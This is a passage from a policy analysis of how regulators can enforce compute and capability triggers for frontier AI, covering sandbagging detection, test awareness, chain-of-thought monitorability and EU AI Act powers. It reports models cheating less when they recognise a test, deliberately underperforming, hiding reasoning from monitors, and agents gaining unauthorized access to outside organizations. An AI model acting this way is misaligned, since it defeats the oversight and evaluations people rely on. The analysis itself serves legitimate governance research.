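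Some newer evidence is less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on one task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a few days, very tentative.

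Developers have looked for the same effect inside their models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved moderately more often than in the ordinary test. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects.

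All of these experiments concern how models behave, but a capability trigger depends on what they can do. A model that cheats less when it recognizes a test hasn't lost any ability. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and other research in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behavior. So far, test recognition is a well-documented reason to doubt safety results but a more speculative reason to doubt capability scores. The case for doubting capability scores could become stronger if models learned that high scores had consequences they would act to avoid.

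#### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers have often relied on reading a model's chain of thought, since a model that planned to fail a test might write down the plan. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening.

AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing could in principle deliberately underperform without any sign of it in its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to do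 so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this without being told to.

In 96% of the runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. This thought is now so common that it hardly helps testers decide which results to distrust. In their own reports, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that requires long reasoning.

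### How testers try to recover hidden ability

Further training has worked best. In the second phase of the auditing game, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the testers ran out of time before trying this on every model and task. They caught Cedar but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

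Part of the difficulty was that training also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to a regulator than it did in the game. If a little training raises a model's score above the trigger, the regulator knows the model can do the task with that training and doesn't need to know why it failed before.

However, the correct answer had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging, because training on other tasks didn't reliably help. In the virus test described earlier, the testers would need biologists to write correct answers to some of the questions and would then train the model on them, creating a copy that would pose risks if it leaked. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than one that deliberately underperforms without such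 training.

Comparing a suspect with a similar model was much less useful. The testers expected prompt changes to improve a sandbagger more than the comparison model. But different honest models responded to different prompts, some of them apparently irrelevant, and Cedar improved less than some honest models. The testers never found a principled way to separate suspicious improvements from innocent ones.

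Reading a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, falls somewhere in between. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize activations associated with deception. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them, and the testers didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later research in which probes worked differently across models and generalized poorly across types of deception.

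Testers can also change a model's activations directly. An earlier comparison found that this failed to recover hidden ability and recommended fine-tuning instead. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly overturned that result with a more targeted intervention, which recovered as much ability as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven models. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that regulators worry about. The researchers had also hidden the ability themselves, using passwords.

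Real use provides evidence from situations that testers did not design. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests examining real conversations because prompts written for tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognize. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Evidence from real use is better for detecting ordinary misconduct than rare abilities. Few users ask a model to design a virus, safeguards block most of those who do, and such evidence appears only after the model is in use.

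### Changes after the test

A model can also become more capable after an accurate test, most simply when its developer gives it new tools. If testers examine a model that can only write text and the developer later lets it run programs and search the internet, the model can do more even though its parameters and their hash stay the same.

Further training changes a model's parameters and can raise its scores after a test. In the auditing game, training on one demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that had never hidden anything, and a developer or a thief could use thousands of demonstrations. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can do the same, and no later agreement with the developer would give testers access to the retrained models.

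Users can also spend more computation on each answer. Suppose a regulator tests a model with 10 million tokens per attempt and finds that it falls just short of the trigger. A year later, falling prices might let an ordinary customer use 100 million. In AISI's simulated network attack, an increase of that size substantially improved the performance of existing models. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to report performance across a range of token budgets instead of a single score. A regulator could then see whether the model was still improving at the largest budget and estimate how soon it might reach the trigger.

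### Weaknesses found inside two companies

Testers can also miss an ability because they haven't thought to look for it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

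Both companies promptly told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so the public learned only that the discoveries had happened "in recent months". If a law had set a capability trigger at finding new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, at least one of these models would probably have crossed it well before anyone outside the companies and the government knew. Without the dates, outsiders can't calculate how long the obligations would have gone unenforced.

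A fixed list of questions with known answers would not have revealed this ability, since nobody knew the answers. Outsiders who test the companies' products may get only refusals, because both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The case also supports testing. The companies looked for the ability before release, reported what they found and gave defenders time to change their systems, though they chose what to look for and whom to tell.

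### Whether the understatement can be small enough

Even if all of this is true, capability triggers may still be workable. Regulators rarely have perfect measurements, and they can allow for an error if they know roughly how large it is. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and careful testers usually understate its score by no more than 12 percentage points. The regulator could set the trigger at 48%. Some developers would face requirements that their models didn't quite justify, but few dangerous models would score below the trigger.

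Much of the evidence supports this view. Larger budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench, so testers can sometimes find the point where more effort stops improving scores. One correct answer undid the sandbagging that had fooled a team for 160 hours. GPT-5.5 didn't underperform when it had an apparent reason to. Testers who stay with a developer for months can also repeat their tests as the model gains tools and training, and compare its scores with the results the developer's own staff get from it. If an earlier version did better than the final one, that would be hard to explain away.

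The size of the error is hard to know. On FrontierMath, models gained 11.7 points on average from a larger budget, but the spread was almost as large, so a margin of 12 points would have been too small for some models. In the hacking exercises, no model had stopped improving, so nobody knows what margin would have been enough. Past errors are also a poor predictor of the error for a developer that has started to cheat, or for a new generation of models that makes better use of large budgets.

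The argument is most convincing when the task is known, correct answers are available, and the developer lets outsiders train the model. Regulators could probably get a usable score for many hacking skills this way. The argument is much weaker for something like the cryptographic discoveries. Testers could give a model a large budget and ask it to break a system that nobody has broken, and they could easily verify a success. But if the model failed, they would have no correct answer to train it on and no good way to estimate how close it had come.

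## How much verified compute says about capability

Suppose a verifier correctly determines that a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The government that asked for the check mostly wants to know other things, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Training compute is indirect evidence of this. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

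### From compute to loss, capability and risk

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 4, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text, because what people write isn't fully predictable.

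The link from compute to loss is the tightest. When a developer trains models of different sizes with the same method, their losses roughly follow a scaling law:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

A scaling law relates a model's loss L to its training compute C by L = E + aC^(−b), where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers find a and b by experiment. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss above E. A 30% error in the compute estimate shifts this part of the loss by about 1%, and an error of a factor of two shifts it by about 3%. The measurement errors in the previous sections can therefore decide whether a model is legally above a threshold, but they make little difference to an estimate of its capability. A bigger problem is that the curve changes when developers find better methods.

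The link from loss to capability is looser. Loss is an average over a large body of text, little of which concerns viruses or hacking, so a particular skill can improve a lot while loss barely changes. Loss is still informative about general ability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) studied 19 models with published weights using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Final pre-training loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The date matters because newer models score higher at the same loss.

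Risk also depends on factors other than capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, lists the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the safety work done on it. Executive Order 14110 partly accounted for training data by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

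### The dispute in 2024

Cohere based its paper on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. Hooker argued that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. In 2012, for example, Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats in images, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. More recently, Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Cohere concluded that thresholds could miss capable models, burden harmless ones and encourage developers to game the count.

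The comparison of Falcon and Llama is weaker than it looks because it uses parameter counts rather than compute. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. Cohere also objected that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds, but that objection no longer applies.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They argued that a threshold only had to identify models that deserved a closer look, and that better evidence could then determine the developer's obligations. They accepted that more efficient training would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

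This reply is persuasive about the purpose of thresholds, and Hooker was right that compute would become a worse proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler also relied on the assumptions that this change would be gradual and that regulators could leave out compute used after pre-training. Both assumptions now look doubtful.

### What has changed since then

#### Better training methods

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less. These included models that had advanced the state of the art, and the old American reporting threshold would not have covered them.

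The statement also conflicts with EconoTimes' figure of about 10²⁷ for leading models. Both could be right if other developers use far more compute than Anthropic, or if the two figures include different operations. No outside auditor has confirmed McCandlish's figure, and Anthropic's chip count couldn't show whether it is correct.

OpenAI's published losses suggest that methods have improved abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the earlier decline came entirely from training compute growing fourfold a year, the long-run rate that Heim and Koessler give, then matching the later decline with compute alone would have required OpenAI to increase training compute by a factor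 of 4^7.1, or about 19,000, in a single year. Chip supplies haven't grown nearly that fast, so something else must explain most of the change. Better methods are the most obvious explanation, but OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and newer models may have seen more code in training.

It is hard to put a general figure on efficiency gains. Epoch AI tries to separate them from the effect of extra compute by combining capability scores with estimates of how much compute each model used. The result can depend heavily on which models are compared, since some developers have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training.

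A compute verifier would not see a better algorithm, because it changes the code while the chips draw about as much power as before. An inspector who re-ran part of the training would have the new code but might not notice the improvement.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one, so the developer does not have to rediscover everything the stronger model learned. Cohere's paper already listed it as a way to improve a model without a matching increase in compute.

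For example, a developer could buy 10 billion tokens of answers from a leading model and use them to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model. By the formula 6 × P × D, the fine-tuning would take 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. If the leading model had 400 billion parameters and used two operations per parameter for each token it generated, producing the answers would take another 8 × 10²¹. The total is about a thousandth of the EU threshold. The answers would cost about $200,000 at $20 per million tokens, the Claude Opus 5.5 price implied by *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). It is less certain how much of the leading model's ability the smaller one would acquire.

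If a developer fine-tunes its model on answers bought from a stronger one, a verifier in the developer's data center would see only a short period of fine-tuning. The seller's billing records would be more informative. They might show a customer buying an unusual amount of text, unless the customer had split the purchase among many accounts. If the stronger model's weights are public, the developer can generate the answers on its own chips, and no seller will have a record of them.

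#### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as programming. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they still favored counting only pre-training compute.

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) gives these values for four OpenAI models:

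| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and still scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. The timing alone doesn't prove that this shift caused the acceleration.

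Reinforcement learning can use a lot of chip time, so compute accounting should detect it, but it is easy to misclassify. The model spends much of a run writing attempts for a program to grade, and its power use during this work may resemble its power use when answering customers. An operator could therefore declare part of a reinforcement learning run as ordinary use.

#### Computation spent on answers

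A finished model can also do better if its user runs it with more computation per answer, as models did in the simulated network attack described earlier. The larger budget in that test was 100 million tokens per attempt. For a 400-billion-parameter model, one such attempt takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 56 hours to perform them.

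These operations leave a trace wherever the model runs, which may be a customer's data center in another country. They happen after training, so they don't change the figure a training trigger uses. A limit on computing capacity would at least restrict how many such attempts an owner could make at once.

### Chinese and American developers

Chinese models are not as far behind American ones as they would be if compute were a good proxy for capability. Huawei's site at Horinger has less than a tenth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and ChinaTalk estimates that all of China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

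The models are much closer than this suggests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a closed model had first matched the scores of leading models with public weights. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. According to Willison, Kimi scored 55 on another index when it first became available in October. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

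If training compute grows fourfold a year and nothing else affects performance, a 93-day lag corresponds to about a 1.4-fold difference in training compute (4^(93/365)). The gap in chips is clearly larger, but we shouldn't expect the two to match, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and one developer's training run needs only a fraction of a country's capacity. New methods also spread, so if they improve quickly and reach both countries, a developer with far fewer chips may be only a few months behind.

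The true lag may also be longer than 93 days. Raschka compares public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has since revealed three internal models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of Fable 5.2. Epoch AI found a longer lag for open-weight models, averaging four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers of open models train partly toward the public tests. But even a ten-month lag would imply only about a threefold shortage of compute by the same calculation.

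Distillation makes the comparison harder to interpret. If a Chinese developer trains on answers from Claude or GPT, part of its model's ability comes from American compute that appears in no estimate of Chinese capacity. Chinese companies can also rent foreign data centers or buy smuggled hardware, which complicates the comparison further, and ChinaTalk's total already includes some of both. The gap between open and closed models is also not the same as the gap between the two countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind and scored below Moonshot's model, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centers.

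An official who inferred China's AI capability from chip counts alone would probably underestimate it. The number of chips may affect how many copies of a model a country can run, or how many experiments its researchers can do, more than it affects how good the country's best public model is.

### Perplexity as a closer measure

In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered other metrics, including "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. They judged it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare perplexity instead.

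Perplexity is another way of stating loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

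Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued publicly for such limits a week later.

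Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute in that it reflects improvements in pre-training methods. If a developer halves the compute needed for training and uses the saving to build a better predictor, the model's perplexity falls even though the total compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity for this reason.

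Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and raised three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable of the two. Second, developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. Third, a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Sina Finance (2026) connects this concern to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

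Ivanov's data on 19 models give a rough measure of the first objection. At constant perplexity, the models' ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. A limit on perplexity might therefore cut the pace of progress by about half. However, the data come from a period with no such limit, and developers who could no longer improve pre-training would presumably put more effort into everything else.

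Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support the idea because they think a partial slowdown is better than none. They worry more about a buildup of unused discoveries. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that abandoned the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly.

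### What an outsider would need to check perplexity

The published figures can't be compared at present because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code. Kaplan therefore compares only how fast the two companies' loss curves fall.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts. The texts would have to be kept secret or written after the models were trained, because a model that has memorized a text predicts it too well. The tester would also have to adjust for token length, which differs between models. A model with a loss of 2.4 per token and five characters per token is slightly better than one with a loss of 2.0 and four characters per token, because its loss per character is 0.48 rather than 0.50.

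The tester then needs the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the probability it assigns to each token of the test text. The finished product isn't enough, because later training changes its predictions. Ivanov could do the whole analysis without any developer's help because the weights were public. For a closed model, the developer would have to grant access, but much less than a test of hacking or virology skills requires. The program is short, the questions aren't dangerous and the result is one number. A trusted execution environment could probably run it without revealing the weights. Running a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 14 hours on one H100.

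A developer who wants a bad result is a harder problem, because under a limit a high loss keeps a model legal and is easy to produce. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite the first time one appears, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to reveal any hidden predictive ability. A developer might also have an innocent reason to stop training models to predict the next token, and the auditor would have to decide whether that counted as cheating.

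A measured loss, like a capability score, therefore proves only that a model can perform at least that well, and the model may be able to do better. The tester also learns nothing about models that the developer withheld. Outsiders know about Anthropic's three internal models because Anthropic chose to put them on a chart. To look for a fourth, they would have to account for how the company had used its chips.

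## Enforcing each kind of trigger within one country

A national regulator can order a developer to answer questions and fine it for lying, which puts it in a much stronger position than a foreign government or a satellite analyst. It still has to show that the trigger applies. This takes good evidence that the model's training compute or abilities exceed the threshold, but not an exact compute figure or a full list of abilities.

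A chip count gives an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used, so it can show that the developer is below a threshold but can't by itself show that the developer has crossed it. A successful capability test gives a lower limit on what a model can do, which is the kind of evidence the regulator needs. But the testers need access to the model first, and they may not know it exists.

### Who holds the evidence

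With a compute trigger, a regulator can start from the records of other companies. These records run out as the questions become more specific:

| What the regulator wants to know | Evidence | Who may have it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the developer had | Invoices, rental and power contracts | Chip sellers, cloud providers, electricity companies |
| How long it used them | Bills and usage logs | Cloud providers |
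| How much of that time went into one model | Training logs, saved copies of the model | Usually nobody |
| Whether an unreleased model exists | Internal documents, staff | Perhaps a cloud provider or an embedded evaluator |
| What the model can do | Test results, or the model itself | Customers and outside testers, if they have access |

Suppose a cloud provider's bills show that a developer rented H100s for 10 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single training run that used more than 28% of that capacity would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That rate is ordinary, but if the developer claims it only managed 25%, a regulator can't disprove the claim from the bills.

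A developer billed for 100 million chip-hours would find it much harder to claim that it had stayed below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which the developer would have to have split among at least 15 models to keep each one below the threshold. Third-party records are therefore most useful against the largest developers, who are also the least likely to deny that they are above the threshold.

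Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. These totals would have the same gaps as other billing records, but a developer with its own data center would still have chip invoices and a power contract that show roughly how much computing it could have done.

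A regulator enforcing a capability trigger starts with less information. If the model is on sale, officials can buy access like anyone else. If only the developer's staff use it, the company holds the model and the test results, and often nobody outside knows the model exists.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises two further problems with capability thresholds. Evaluators who use different methods can reach different conclusions, and a small difference may decide whether the law applies. Developers also plan a model's compute in advance, but can't reliably tell what the model will be able to do until they have trained it. They can't plausibly claim to be surprised when a model exceeds a compute threshold, but they sometimes can when it exceeds a capability threshold, which makes it harder to show that they were at fault.

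### The EU AI Act

#### A capability rule with a compute presumption

The AI Act's legal test is about capability, although the Act is best known for its compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines these capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

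Under the presumption, the Commission only has to establish the amount of compute, and the provider must then show that the model is less capable than expected for that amount.

Under *Article 52*, the process begins with the provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after the provider learns that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run starts, so a notification can be due before there is a model to test. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and explain the method. Providers may use either of the formulas given earlier.

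The permitted error of 30% could also make fines harder to impose. If investigators find that a model was over the threshold but the provider's estimate was below it and within the margin, the Commission could apply the Act's obligations to the model and still have trouble showing that the estimate was negligent.

The guidelines also exclude some computation. Providers needn't count operations repeated to save memory, or the training of separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. When one model learns from another through distillation, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. A company could spend 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a model for its own staff, then use it to teach a smaller model that takes 5 × 10²⁴. If it sold only the smaller model, that product would fall below the threshold even though the company's total compute was well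 above it. The Commission takes a broad view of a model's life cycle and might treat the student as a later version of the teacher, but the guidelines leave this unclear.

#### Rebuttal and designation

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't have high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, it should submit achieved or forecast test scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, parameter count and training data. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because safeguards manage the risk but don't change the classification. The obligations continue while the Commission considers the case. If the provider wins, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

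It makes sense to put this burden on the provider. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a provider seeking an exemption has a reason not to draw out its model's full abilities in testing. If the Commission had to prove that the model was capable, every doubt about the testing would help the provider, even though the provider could do the most to resolve it.

According to the guidelines, only compute currently triggers notification, whether the developer trained the model from scratch or modified someone else's. A provider whose model used 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, would have no duty to notify the Commission even if the model matched the best in the world. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

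It would use the criteria in Annex XIII for this. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the list, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute used for training. The annex also covers test results and the number of users. A model's reach is easier to establish than its ability, and the annex presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption doesn't help with a model used only inside the company.

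When the obligations begin depends on how the model was classified. If the Commission designates it under Annex XIII, the obligations start when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the obligations start from the day the model met the condition. A provider that hides a model above the compute threshold can therefore be fined for the whole period, while one that doesn't disclose an efficient model below the threshold may face no fine.

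#### Powers to obtain evidence

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those prove insufficient.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention cloud companies, chip sellers or electricity suppliers, so the Commission can't use it to demand their records. This weakens what should be the main practical advantage of a compute trigger, which is that businesses other than the provider hold independent records. The Commission can still ask the provider for its copies of those businesses' bills, and the businesses can volunteer their own. The EU's Digital Services Act goes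 further and lets the Commission question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach.

The Commission has much stronger powers to examine a model. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information the office received was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk in a model already classified as posing it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that the Commission can demand the weights, the source code, access to the machines that run the model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have.

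The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider's staff can't read the test questions. It can set a minimum speed for the model's responses, since a tester with a slow connection might run out of time before reaching the token budgets at which the model performs best. On paper, this is more than any of the voluntary access agreements described earlier provide, and the provider can't decline.

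The AI Office will still need people who can use this access. It may appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Some of the most experienced evaluators have recently worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the guidelines, outside evaluation is also a young field whose methods may be inconsistent at first.

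Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the substantive rules, withholding a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. This helps when evidence surfaces late, such as when an employee speaks up after leaving. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

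It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model that the developer never releases. The Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. One of its recitals treats some internal use as equivalent to placing a model on the market, but excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses its best model only to speed up its own research might rely on that exception.

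#### The threshold since 2025

As of July 27, 2026, the threshold in the Commission's text of the Act is still 10²⁵. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, which it can do without a new law.

Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described a February 2026 internal note that included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

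Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork, but it could exempt some of the most capable models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. If the Commission adopted the higher figure, it might have to designate those models individually, using criteria it had put off developing.

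#### The first inquiries

The Commission began using its powers within weeks of receiving them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

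As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip into January.

The dispute so far is about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree, and some point to the exemption for research. The Commission can reply that under its guidelines a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

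If the Commission wins that argument, it will be much easier to apply a capability trigger to models still under development. If it loses, the access powers in the July regulation may mainly help with models on the market, which outsiders can already test to some extent. The inquiries provide little evidence about compute, since nobody seems to be disputing the number of operations. They also began with incidents the companies had disclosed themselves, so they don't show that the Commission could discover a model a company wanted to hide.

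### The United States

#### Federal reporting and its repeal

Executive Order 14110 came closer than the EU's rules to using third-party evidence, because it also covered the owners of large computing clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, plus fast networking.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes two sets of rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to carry out the order. One would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. The other would have required developers to report their planned and current training, safety test results, and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. Officials could then have compared a developer's reports with those of its cloud providers.

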